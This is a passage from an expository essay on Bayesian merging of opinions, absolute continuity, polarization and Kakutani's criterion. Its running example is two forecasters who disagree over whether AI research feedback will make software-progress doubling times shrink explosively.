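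Merging therefore has probability 1 under Pᵃ and 0 under Pˢ, so its overall probability is δ. The converse theorem follows, since Ann can be certain of merging only if δ is 1. Kalai and Lehrer assumed in their proof that each stage of the evidence picks out one item from a list of possible findings. Nielsen and Stewart proved the theorem without this assumption.

The likelihood ratio from the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also shows where δ comes from. With the dogmatic Ben, Zₙ is 0.7 plus 0.3 times the Bayes factor for X against E. Ben is certain that this Bayes factor will tend to zero and that Zₙ will therefore tend to 0.7, yet his expectation of Zₙ is 1 at every finite stage. The other 0.3 comes from runs of data that look explosive. Ben gives these runs less and less probability as they grow longer, but Zₙ becomes so large on them that they keep contributing to the expectation.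 In the limit their probability is zero, and their contribution disappears. With the near-zero Ben, no contribution is lost in the limit, because Zₙ can never exceed 300,000.

### Shared evidence that drives people apart

Merging theorems describe the long run, but all real evidence is finite. A limited amount of evidence can widen the gap between Ann and Ben, who starts near zero, while both move towards X with Ann ahead. Shared evidence can also move two people in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart describe an experiment, published by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime saw the same conflicting studies and each side became more convinced of its original view. Some psychologists concluded that no rational method of handling evidence could have this result.

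Nielsen and Stewart show with an election that Bayes' rule can. Two parties have two candidates each, and two polling experts give the four candidates these chances of winning the general election:

| | Party 1, candidate 1 | Party 1, candidate 2 | Party 2, candidate 3 | Party 2, candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

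The first expert gives party 1 a chance of 5/12 and the second gives it 7/12. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert thinks party 1 has chosen its weaker candidate and party 2 its stronger one, so he lowers party 1's chance to 1/3. The second expert considers candidate 1 the strongest of the four, so he raises party 1's chance to 2/3. Neither expert started with an extreme opinion or made a mistake.

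Evidence moves two people's probabilities in opposite directions exactly when they disagree about which side it favours. The first expert thinks the primary results are 0.7 times as probable if party 1 goes on to win as if it loses, while the second thinks they are 1.43 times as probable. Ann and Ben agree on how probable any data are under X and under E, so their probabilities for X cannot move in opposite directions. They could if Ann and Ben also disagreed about the causes of fast progress. If Ben thought that a run of short doublings usually came from a burst of spending that would soon end, the same run could raise Ann's probability for explosive feedback and lower his.

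In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people agree on the probability of an event until a coin toss divides them. One gives some claim G a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%. Both think the coin is fair and independent of G. The event is that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails, and both people give this 50%. If the coin lands heads, the event is true exactly when G is true, so their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%. Tails would separate them just as far. If they had started with 0% and 100% for G, they would end with 0% and 100% for the event, and no later evidence could change that. A zero prior on one question can thus create a permanent disagreement about another on which both people started with an open mind.

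Two people can move apart about one event without the distance between their probabilities over all events rising. In the election example, that distance is 1/3 both before and after the primaries. Nielsen and Stewart also give starting probabilities for which it rises from 7/24 to 1/3, and others for which it falls from 5/8 to 1/3. In both cases, the experts still move apart about which party will win.

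Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2026) works out which kinds of divergence are possible. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff had earlier proved that when a question's possible answers form a single finite scale, such as policies ranging from liberal to conservative, a public signal cannot shift one person's whole distribution down the scale and another's up. Danenberg finds that with two or more scales, people can diverge in this way on all of them at once.

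In Danenberg's example, two people are unsure whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative, and likewise for immigration policy. The first gives probability 3/8 to liberal policies on both issues, 1/8 to conservative policies on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed combinations, which adds up to 5/8 for the liberal policy on each issue. The second person has the mirror-image opinion and gives it 3/8. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person's probability for the liberal policy rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the second person's falls to 1/4. With two issues and two positions on each, this is essentially the only kind of evidence that can permanently polarize people on both issues.

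The divergence lasts if no later signal distinguishes the two remaining combinations. This divergence doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because these people end up making the same forecasts of future signals and disagree about something the signals never reveal. The Consensus-or-Polarization Law excludes this situation by requiring that the data eventually settle every event.

Danenberg also finds limits to polarization. In the example, both people become more confident that the conservative policy is right on both issues at once, with the first going from 1/8 to 1/4 and the second from 3/8 to 3/4. Other signals can make people diverge about joint claims like this, which say that the truth lies above some level on every scale, but that divergence cannot last as signals accumulate. No single signal can make them diverge at once about all the claims that would remain true if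 the values on the scales were higher. Danenberg suggests that surveys showing polarization on combinations of issues would be harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating than the usual findings about separate issues.

### How strong the condition is

When a question has a finite list of answers, absolute continuity requires only that nobody be dogmatic. Anyone who gives some probability to every answer meets the condition with respect to everyone else.

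However, someone who considers all endless sequences of coin tosses equally likely still gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss after a thousand heads in a row. Miller and Sanchirico call the uniform distribution over such sequences "highly opinionated".

No other prior avoids the problem. Nielsen and Stewart point out that in large spaces no probability measure exists with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous. The doubling times show why, because each exact value of β makes a different long-run slope certain, and no sequence can have two long-run slopes. Ben can therefore give a probability above 10% to fewer than ten of these slopes, a probability above 1% to fewer than a hundred, and so on, which means he can give positive probability to at most a countable list of them. The possible values of β form a continuum, so he must give zero to nearly every exact value. For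 independent observations from a family of distributions, such as coins of different biases, QuantEcon states that a learner's opinion meets the condition with respect to the true process only if the learner gives positive probability to the exact true value.

Even a disagreement that shrinks toward zero can violate the condition. In another of QuantEcon's examples, two people expect independent measurements with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Their expected values for the m-th measurement differ by 2/√m, which falls to 0.02 by the ten-thousandth measurement. A 1948 theorem by Kakutani implies that their opinions are still mutually singular, because the squares of these differences add up to infinity. If the differences were 2/m instead, the sum would be finite, and the two people would give zero probability to the same events.

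Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, ask how often two people would meet the condition if they drew their priors at random. Suppose each person tosses a coin at every fork in the tree of possible records to choose between probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The two will differ at about half of the forks on any path, so they will keep disagreeing about the next observation however long they watch. Miller and Sanchirico prove that, for a wide range of ways to draw priors, two independent draws are mutually singular with probability 1.

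People do not choose their opinions in this way. They go to the same schools, read the same papers and borrow one another's models. The theorem shows only that agreement about what is possible must come from a common source like these, because Bayes' rule does not produce it. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer used merging to argue that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another. Their result assumes absolute continuity, which they supported with a stronger assumption, the "grain of truth", under which each player's prior gives positive probability to the exact description of how the others play. Miller and Sanchirico object that with a continuum of possible descriptions, this requires players to know a great deal before the game begins. If the players agree in advance on a countable list that contains the truth, they can easily give each item positive probability, but they have then already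 done most of the learning by choosing the list.

One defence is that scientists do share statistical models. The philosopher John Earman has suggested that decisions about what to rule out help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if a community is defined as people who rule out the same things, its members' agreement about what is possible doesn't show how common such agreement is. They also object to using the condition to distinguish radical disagreements from ordinary ones, since two people who give an event probabilities of 1% and 99% can meet it, even though they differ far more than two people who fail it by giving zero and one in a million.

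The condition is reasonable when two people share a model with a few unknown quantities. Miller and Sanchirico accept this for independent, identically distributed observations, an example that goes back to Blackwell and Dubins. The growth law could be the shared model for AI progress. If Ann and Ben both accept it, along with the starting point and the distribution of measurement errors, then only β is unknown, and δ depends only on their priors for β. Suppose Ann spreads 70% of her probability smoothly over values below zero and 30% over values above zero, while Ben spreads all of his over the values below zero. Then δ is 0.7, as before. If Ben also spread a millionth of his probability over all the positive values that Ann considers, δ would be 1.

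The way they spread their probabilities also matters. Suppose Ann keeps her original opinion, which allows only β = 0 and β = 0.1, while Ben spreads his probability smoothly from −0.5 to 0.5. Ben now takes explosive feedback as seriously as its absence and considers far more possibilities than Ann does. But he gives probability zero to each of the two exact values she allows, so δ is 0, and their forecasts of the whole future stay at the maximum distance forever. Still, if β is 0.1, Ben's estimate of it will become more and more precise, and he and Ann will eventually give nearly the same forecast for the next doubling.

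## Agreeing on forecasts without agreeing on the explanation

Merging theorems compare people's probabilities for what they will observe, and people can agree on those while explaining the observations differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect each doubling to take about 7% less time than the last, as X predicts, but Ann is certain that the cause is feedback and Ben is certain that it is growing research budgets. They give the same probability to every possible series of doubling times, so the distance between their forecasts is zero from the start, and no doubling time can show either of them to be wrong about the cause.

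A person's beliefs can also converge to the truth without their forecasts improving. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) describes an example by Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky in which someone watches tosses of a fair coin and treats every possible infinite sequence of results as a separate hypothesis. Each toss rules out sequences that held half of the remaining probability, so the observer's beliefs converge to the true sequence, but their probability for heads on the next toss stays at 50%.

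### Weak merging

Full merging requires agreement about the entire future, which is more than most forecasters need. Kalai and Lehrer studied players in long games who value payoffs less the later they come, and proposed a weaker requirement because such players don't need forecasts of the infinitely distant future. Ben's forecasts weakly merge with Ann's if, for every fixed number k, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the next k observations tends to 0 with P-probability 1. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, points out that checking k = 1 is enough when each observation has finitely many possible values.

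Weak merging is much easier to achieve than full merging, as a coin example shows. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and has seen h heads in n tosses gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. This is Laplace's rule. Its forecasts weakly merge with the truth for every possible bias, but, as with the Beta priors earlier, they never fully merge because the prior is continuous.

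*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* links the two kinds of merging to the likelihood ratio. Full merging requires the total evidence against the learner to stay bounded, while weak merging requires the evidence added by each new observation to shrink to zero. Suppose 65% of coin tosses land heads. After 10,000 tosses, the results are about 84 times as probable under the true bias as under Laplace's rule, and after a million tosses, about 836 times. The ratio grows without limit, but the factor by which each toss multiplies it approaches 1.

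Even in the weak sense, no prior can learn every process, because for any prior there is a process that always produces whichever observation the prior considers less likely. Noguchi identifies which collections a single prior can weakly learn, using rules that sort all possible past records into finitely many classes and give the same forecast for every record in a class. For example, a rule might look only at the last two observations. A prior can learn a collection of processes if and only if there is a countable list of rules such that, for each process and any margin of error, some rule on the list eventually matches the process within that margin. One prior can therefore learn every coin, and every process whose next step depends on a limited number of previous ones. Full merging is much more restrictive, since no prior achieves it even for all coins.

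These rules refer only to records, so a person can learn one without accepting any explanation of why it holds. Ben's list could include a rule for steadily shrinking doubling times even if he gives zero probability to feedback.

### Almost weak merging

Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) relaxes the requirement further. Under almost weak merging, forecasts of the near future only have to be close at almost all times, so two people may disagree forever if their disagreements become rare. For example, they could differ only about observations number 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up a thousand of the first million. The paper shows that almost weak merging often holds without absolute continuity, for instance when a prior is spread around the true process, even if the prior gives that exact process no probability.

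Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove a general result of this kind for stationary processes, whose statistical pattern does not change over time. A Bayesian who is sure only that a process is stationary will, at almost all times, forecast the next observation nearly as well as someone who knows all its long-run frequencies, though in one of their examples the exceptions never stop. Doubling times under X are not stationary because they keep shrinking, but the ratio of each measured doubling time to the previous one is stationary. The result therefore applies to forecasts of that ratio if Ann and Ben round it to finitely many values.

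The names of these concepts vary. Al-Najjar and Shmaya write "merges" for weak merging and "weakly merges" for almost weak merging. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) uses "weak merging" for Diaconis and Freedman's older idea about whether posteriors converge on the true value of a parameter.

### Kakutani's criterion

For independent observations, Kakutani's 1948 theorem shows exactly how fast forecasts must converge for full merging. Suppose two people expect measurements with normally distributed errors that have the same fixed standard deviation, and let δₘ be the gap between their expected values for the m-th measurement, in standard deviations. The two opinions are mutually absolutely continuous if the sum of all the δₘ² is finite, and mutually singular otherwise.

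The proof uses the square root of the likelihood ratio Zₙ. By Ben's probabilities, Zₙ itself always has an expected value of 1, which reveals nothing. The expected value of its square root is

e^(−(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/8)

If the sum of squares is infinite, this tends to zero, and Ben is certain that Zₙ will too, which means the data will count against Ann's opinion without limit. Ann is equally certain that the data will count against his, so each gives probability 1 to an event that the other gives probability 0. If the sum is finite, Zₙ loses none of its expected value in the limit, and the opinions are mutually absolutely continuous.

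QuantEcon derives the exact distance. After n measurements, add up the squares of all the gaps still to come and call the square root of the total σₙ. Then

dₙ = 2Φ(σₙ/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The same formula gives the distance for the next measurement alone if that measurement's gap replaces σₙ. The table applies it after 100 measurements.

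| Gap for the m-th measurement, in standard deviations | Distance for the next measurement | Distance for the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69(m − 1), as between E and X | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2/√m | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2/m | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 0 after the tenth measurement | 0 | 0 |

With gaps of 2/√m, forecasts merge weakly but not fully. The two people nearly agree about the next measurement, but their small differences add up. The distance between their forecasts is 0.24 for the next ten measurements, 0.88 for the next thousand and 1 for all future measurements together.

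Real observers' forecasts depend on what they have already seen, and Kabanov, Lipcer and Shiryaev extended the criterion to such forecasts in 1977. For series of zeros and ones in which both people consider every finite record possible, Ann's opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's exactly when she is certain that the squared differences between their next-step forecasts will have a finite sum. The theorem measures these differences by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. This explains the result for Laplace's rule. After n tosses, an estimate of the coin's bias is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the squared errors shrink like 1/n and their sum grows without limit, at the rate of log n. Ben fails to merge fully with Ann for the same reason when he spreads his prior smoothly over β.

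*The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that if absolute continuity holds, next-step forecasts converge at a rate of 1/√t at almost all times t. It also shows that if the forecasts converge at a rate of 1/t, absolute continuity holds.

*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) relates the sum of squares to betting gains. As in Vovk's 2023 theorem, each forecaster faces a bettor who starts with one unit of capital. For normal errors of fixed size, the bettors can guarantee that the product of their capitals after n measurements is e^((δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/4), whatever the measurements are. If one forecaster follows E and the other X, and measurement errors are 10%, the squared gaps for the first ten doublings add up to 137, so at least one bettor must finish with about 27 million units or more. Ten doublings are therefore certain to discredit at least one forecaster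 badly, even if neither hypothesis is true. Vovk also shows that when the sum is finite, a bettor can discredit either forecaster whenever the other has failed.

Merging theorems usually hold "with P-probability 1", which doesn't specify the data sequences on which merging might fail. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) identifies such sequences for computable opinions about zeros and ones, meaning opinions that a computer could calculate. The paper uses a standard definition, under which a sequence is random relative to Ann's opinion if it passes every computable statistical test of a certain broad kind. For a fair coin, one such test checks that the share of heads tends to a half. The paper proves that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when Ann's next-step forecasts along it converge quickly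 with those of every observer whose opinion is computable and starts close enough to hers.

"Close enough" means that Ann's expected value for the logarithm of Zₙ never exceeds some fixed bound. If Ann and Ben coded their measurements as zeros and ones, the near-zero Ben would qualify, because Zₙ cannot exceed 300,000 and its logarithm cannot exceed about 12.6. The dogmatic Ben would not qualify, because Ann gives a 30% chance to data that make Zₙ grow without limit. Every closeness condition that Huttegger and colleagues consider implies absolute continuity. Their theorem therefore describes more precisely where weak merging happens, but it does not cover observers who have ruled out the truth.

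### When growth reaches a ceiling

A real episode of explosive feedback would end at some physical limit. Suppose the limit comes after ten doublings, and Ann and Ben agree that each later doubling will take two years because it has to wait for new hardware. They disagree only about the first ten. Ann gives a 30% chance that feedback will make the doubling times shrink as under X, and Ben is certain that each doubling will take eight months.

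The squared gaps now add up to 137 and then stop, so by Kakutani's criterion Ann's and Ben's forecasts will merge despite Ben's zero prior, as in the earlier example of a temporary speed-up. If feedback does occur, the distance between their forecasts is still about 0.998 after nine doublings, but it falls to zero after the tenth and remains zero.

They still disagree about what happened. The ten measurements together supply 68 nats of evidence for feedback on average, which raises Ann's odds to more than 10²⁹ to 1. Ben's probability of feedback must remain at zero, and he attributes the whole episode to measurement error. His forecasts have become as good as Ann's only because the period in which feedback made a difference is over, so the merging would not have helped anyone who relied on him to prepare for that period.

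The disagreement about the cause could also matter again. If AI systems later began to speed up hardware design, Ann would expect a second run of shrinking doubling times and Ben would again expect none. If such episodes could recur forever, the squared gaps between their forecasts would have an infinite sum, and the forecasts would not merge.

### Extrapolating the last doubling

A person can deny explosive feedback and still be much more flexible than Ben, for example by always predicting that the next doubling will take as long as the last one. In the world of X, without measurement noise, each of these forecasts is only about 7% too long. Ben always predicts eight months, so his forecast for the eleventh doubling is twice the true value.

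The extrapolator's error shrinks in days, from 16 for the second doubling to 9 for the eleventh, but it never shrinks as a percentage, so these forecasts do not merge with the truth even weakly. The error is far greater over longer stretches. The table shows what each forecaster expects after ten doublings, which take five years.

| Further doublings | Years needed under X | Extrapolator's forecast | Ben's forecast |
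|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 36 | 67 |

The extrapolator expects a hundred more doublings to take about 36 years, but in the model they all happen in the remaining five. Until then, no forecast of a single doubling has been wrong by more than 7%.

In principle, a track record can expose this mistake. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, proved that merging with the true process is equivalent to being calibrated, meaning that in the long run events happen as often as the forecasts imply. With measurement errors of 10%, the extrapolator gives a 50% chance that the next measured doubling will be shorter than the last. Under X this happens 69% of the time. But the first ten doublings allow only nine such comparisons, of which about six would come out shorter, instead of the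 four or five that the extrapolator expects, so the failure would be hard to notice.

The extrapolator could also explain away the overall trend. If doubling times wander at random, with typical steps of 14%, a fall as large as the one from the first doubling to the tenth has a probability of about 7%. Ben would have seen measurements he considered astronomically unlikely. Because the extrapolator's denial is more flexible than Ben's, it gives better short-range forecasts and is harder to refute.

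To merge weakly with X, the extrapolator would have to project the shrinkage in doubling times as well as the last doubling time. An extrapolator who does this is forecasting explosive growth, whether or not they believe in feedback.

### Which agreement is enough

Agreement about the next few doublings is enough for decisions whose results come soon. A company that rents computing power by the month loses little by using the extrapolator's forecasts. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that even almost weak merging with the truth is enough for someone who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and cares about the average result. Over a long enough period, a person using those beliefs will do nearly as well as someone who knows the true process.

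This guarantee assumes that no single decision matters very much. If a few decisions carry most of the stakes, forecasts that rarely fail may still fail on those. Impatient people also need a stronger guarantee, because early mistakes hurt them most. *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Sorin, 1999) describes a stronger guarantee for observers whose prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the true process. With high probability, the number of times their next-step forecasts are wrong by more than a given amount stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the size of the grain, not on the rival hypotheses. If X is true, this guarantee covers the near-zero Ben but not the dogmatic Ben. With a grain of one in a million, though, the near-zero Ben's limit may be very high.

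Plans with a long lead time require agreement about many doublings at once, and under explosive growth that number keeps rising. Weak merging covers any fixed number of doublings, but under X a fixed number takes less and less time. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build. At the start, two years contain about 3 doublings. After ten doublings they contain about 7, and after twenty they contain about 23. Soon afterwards, two years is longer than all the time remaining in the model. People planning two years ahead would then need to agree about the whole future, or about the ceiling that cuts it short.

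Forecasts are not enough for someone who wants to change the outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an artificial agent that learns by acting can learn to predict the results of what it does, but in general does not learn what would have followed from actions it never takes, because it gets no evidence about them. Ann, who credits feedback for the shrinking doubling times, and the Ben who credits research budgets are in the same position. They make identical forecasts as long as budgets and automation rise together. But if companies stopped using AI systems for research and kept raising their budgets, Ann would expect the acceleration to end and Ben would expect it to continue. A government could not tell from past doubling times which of them to believe, but it could tell from a period in which budgets and automation moved separately.

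## How much data a near-zero prior needs

The merging theorems do not say how many doublings it takes to persuade a Ben who starts with a tiny positive probability for explosive feedback, but the running example lets us calculate it. Write ε for the probability that Ben gives X at the start. He reaches even odds once the data supply

ln((1 − ε)/ε)

nats of evidence for X. This comes to 4.6 nats if he starts at 1%, 13.8 if he starts at one in a million, and 27.6 if he starts at one in a trillion. Because of the logarithm, making Ben a thousand times more doubtful adds only 6.9 nats.

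### Evidence per doubling

The earlier examples assumed measurement errors of 10%, which is optimistic because software progress is hard to measure. Suppose instead that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical reading is about 35% too high or 26% too low. Ann and Ben know the starting rate of 0.67 years per doubling.

After k doublings, X predicts a logarithm of the next doubling time that is 0.1 × ln 2 × k = 0.0693k lower than E predicts. Dividing by 0.3 gives a gap of 0.231k standard deviations. A measurement that falls x standard deviations below E's prediction adds

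gap · x − gap²/2

nats of evidence for X, by the formula that QuantEcon uses for normally distributed measurements. If X is true, x is on average equal to the gap, so the measurement adds gap²/2 = 0.0267k² nats on average. The expected evidence from n doublings is therefore

0.0267 × (0² + 1² + … + (n − 1)²) = 0.0267 × (n − 1)n(2n − 1)/6

The first doubling contributes no evidence, because both hypotheses predict the same value for it. Ten doublings give an expected 0.0267 × 285 = 7.6 nats. The table shows when the expected evidence first reaches the amount each prior requires.

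| Starting probability of X | Nats needed for even odds | Doublings | Years, if X is true | Growth of software by then | Next doubling, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Ann) | 0.8 | 6 | 3.4 | 64-fold | 5.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9 | 4.6 | 512-fold | 4.3 |
| one in a thousand | 6.9 | 10 | 5.0 | 1,024-fold | 4.0 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 13 | 5.9 | 8,192-fold | 3.3 |
| one in a trillion | 27.6 | 16 | 6.7 | 65,536-fold | 2.7 |
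| one in 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 31 | 8.8 | 2 billion-fold | 0.9 |

If Ben's prior is one in a trillion rather than 1%, he reaches even odds only about two years later, though software improves another 128-fold in that time. The number of doublings he needs rises slowly as his prior shrinks because the evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number he has seen. After thirteen doublings, the last three have supplied more than half of the evidence.

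Ben therefore changes his mind late and quickly. If he starts at one in a million and the evidence arrives at its expected rate, his probability for X is 0.2% after ten doublings, 42% after twelve, 97% after thirteen and 99.97% after fourteen. This rise takes 1.2 years. For most of the first five years, his survey answers would hardly change.

The number of doublings Ben needs to pass even odds varies by chance. After thirteen doublings, the evidence averages 17.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 5.9. The probability that he is past even odds is about 6% after ten doublings, 73% after thirteen and 96% after fifteen.

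A small ε delays Ben but also protects him from false alarms. If E is true, the Bayes factor for X is a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches a million is at most one in a million. Ann needs a factor of only 2.3 to reach even odds, and by the same argument, the chance that noise alone takes her there is at most 43%.

The calculation also works in reverse. In his textbook chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the physicist E. T. Jaynes credits Good with using probability theory backwards to measure how strongly people believe something. Ben may not know whether his prior is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, but he may be able to say how many shrinking doublings would bring him to even odds. If he answers ten, his ε is about one in 2,000. An answer of twelve implies about one in 730,000, and sixteen about one in 240 trillion. Someone who finds one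 in 240 trillion absurd has a reason to expect to reach even odds in fewer than sixteen doublings.

A physical limit on growth would also limit the evidence. If the explosion ends after ten doublings, those doublings supply 7.6 nats of evidence on average, so only people who started above about one in 2,000 can expect to reach even odds. The Ben who started at one in a million would end at about 0.2%, even though feedback had caused a thousandfold improvement.

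These figures describe what someone with a given prior would come to believe if X were true and if that person's assumptions about the starting rate, the errors and the possible alternatives were correct. Each of these assumptions affects the result. The figures are not evidence for or against X.

### An unknown starting rate

Ann and Ben might not know how long a doubling took before any feedback began. A run of short doublings could then mean only that progress was always faster than they thought. Suppose both regard all starting rates as about equally plausible. Only the slope of the doubling times then counts as evidence, and the sum of k² gives way to the sum of squared distances from the average k. The expected evidence is

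0.0267 × n(n² − 1)/12

which for long records is about a quarter of what it was. Starting at 1%, Ben now needs 13 doublings, which take 5.9 years. Starting at one in a million he needs 19, which take 7.3 years, and at one in a trillion 24, which take 8.1 years. By then software has improved about 8,000-fold, 500,000-fold and 17 million-fold respectively. For the most doubtful of these Bens, not knowing the starting rate costs eight extra doublings, more than the seven that separate a prior of one in a trillion from a prior of 1%. A reliable record from before AI systems did much research would therefore be worth a great deal.

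### Faster explosions and noisier measurements

If the starting rate is again known, the evidence for any β and error σ is (β ln 2)²/(2σ²) times the same sum of squares. The next table shows how many doublings Ben needs if he starts at one in a million, with the years they take in brackets.

| Feedback exponent β | Errors of 0.1 | Errors of 0.3 | Errors of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 (5.8) | 19 (9.5) | 30 (12.7) |
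| 0.1 | 7 (3.8) | 13 (5.9) | 19 (7.3) |
| 0.2 | 5 (2.6) | 8 (3.5) | 13 (4.3) |
| 0.39 | 3 (1.6) | 6 (2.3) | 8 (2.5) |

The number of doublings Ben needs depends only on the ratio of β to σ. He needs fewer when the explosion is steeper, but he also has less time. At β = 0.39, the value that Chan and colleagues use, and errors of 0.3, he reaches even odds after 2.3 years, about half a year before growth becomes infinite in the model.

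Whether the errors are independent matters even more. Suppose the doubling time changes at random by about 14% after each doubling, and each change persists. X adds a downward drift of 7% per doubling to these changes, and E adds none. The two predictions no longer separate steadily as the record grows, because each new doubling gives information only about the latest change. It contributes 0.12 nats, however long the record is. Ben then needs about 113 doublings, far more than he needs with independent errors of 30%. That is an improvement by a factor of 10³⁴, which some physical limit would surely prevent.

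### Rival explanations

So far Ben has compared X with a single alternative, in which nothing changes. Jaynes shows that this kind of comparison can be misleading in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, which discusses an experiment on extrasensory perception. A researcher who considers only telepathy and luck can end up with a probability for telepathy that has more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. Other scientists remain unconvinced because they also consider deception, which explains the results equally well and which they thought more likely than telepathy from the start. More data of the same kind cannot change their minds until the experimenter makes deception less plausible than telepathy.

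Ben also has alternatives of this kind. In one, doubling times fall once, after a single advance, and then stay constant. Over the first ten doublings, the version that best matches X has them falling from eight months to about five after the fourth doubling. The table gives the expected evidence for X against this alternative and others, with errors of 0.3.

| Account that competes with X | Nats after 5 doublings | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
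|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time, starting rate known | 0.8 | 7.6 | 27 | 66 |
| Constant doubling time, starting rate unknown | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 18 |
| One jump, with the date and size that fit best | 0.08 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Growth rate rises along an S-curve to ten times its starting value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Research investment rises just fast enough, and nobody measures it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

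Five doublings favor X over a jump by a factor of only 1.08, whatever anyone's prior. If Ann gave X 30% and a jump the other 70%, she would raise X to about 32%. The size of ε therefore has almost no effect on what people learn from such data.

Suppose Ben gives X a probability of one in a million and a jump 1%. After ten doublings, he is about 90% sure that a jump has happened, and his probability for X is about 0.02%. He has changed his mind greatly, but toward the less surprising explanation. To believe X, he must overcome prior odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of a jump, using evidence that distinguishes the two only slowly. That takes until about the twenty-second doubling instead of the thirteenth, and by then software has improved four million-fold. This calculation favors the jump because it lets Ben choose the jump's date and size after seeing the data. A full Bayesian calculation would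 spread the 1% over many dates and sizes in advance, which would help X by a few nats.

Doubling times alone cannot distinguish feedback from rising research investment, but measurements of the investment can help. If the growth law has λ = 0.2 and b = 0.1, then β = 0.1 under full automation. Research input would have to rise a thousandfold during the first ten doublings, in five years, to imitate X without feedback. A 32-fold rise over 6.7 years would be enough to keep the doubling time constant, and the difference between the two rises should be visible in budgets. With λ = 1 and b = 0.5, however, a 64-fold rise would imitate X, and distinguishing it from the 32-fold rise for a constant doubling time would require much better records of research input.

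Under the S-curve in the table, progress at first accelerates almost as it does under X, then levels off at a higher rate. After twenty doublings, when software has improved a million-fold, the expected evidence against the S-curve is only 1.7 nats, a factor of less than six. But if Ben holds this view, he is hardly a skeptic about the next few years. He expects the acceleration and disagrees with Ann only about how far it will go, whereas someone who believes in a single jump disagrees with her about the next doubling.

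Analysts of real data also have to choose between curves that fit similarly well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reanalyzed the research group METR's data on the time horizons of fifteen leading AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR had fitted an exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve that was steepest in June 2025 and had already begun to flatten. They suggest that training models to reason step by step produced a second wave of progress after an earlier one had levelled off. Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, although it also had one more adjustable number. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and conclude that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. The time horizons are estimated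 with a statistical model, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recomputes them with one that predicts the AI models' successes better than METR's does, so people who disagree about how to turn test results into measurements can also disagree about the evidence.

### A limit on Ben's total loss

The number of doublings Ben needs depends on the details of the example, but a simple limit on how badly he can forecast holds regardless of them. The limit is stated in terms of logarithmic loss, under which a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened loses ln(1/q) nats.

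Ben's probability for any record is ε times its probability under X, plus whatever his other hypotheses contribute. The other contributions cannot be negative, so

Q(record) ≥ ε · X(record)

Dividing by ε · Q(record) and taking logarithms gives

ln(X(record)/Q(record)) ≤ ln(1/ε)

The left side is Ben's total loss minus the total loss of someone who believed X from the start. If Ben's prior on X is one in a million, this difference can never exceed 13.8 nats, no matter how long the record is or how many rival explanations he considers. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) points out that the limit holds whatever process generates the data. The limit is useful when X forecasts well, because Ben then cannot do much worse. A dogmatic Ben, whose prior on X is zero, has no such limit because ln(1/0) is infinite.

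Bayes' rule limits Ben's extra loss. His current probability for X is ε · X(record)/Q(record), so his extra loss so far equals the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown from ε. Each extra nat he loses multiplies the probability by e ≈ 2.7. Since the probability cannot exceed 1, his extra loss cannot exceed ln(1/ε) nats. In the running example, he eventually loses almost exactly this amount.

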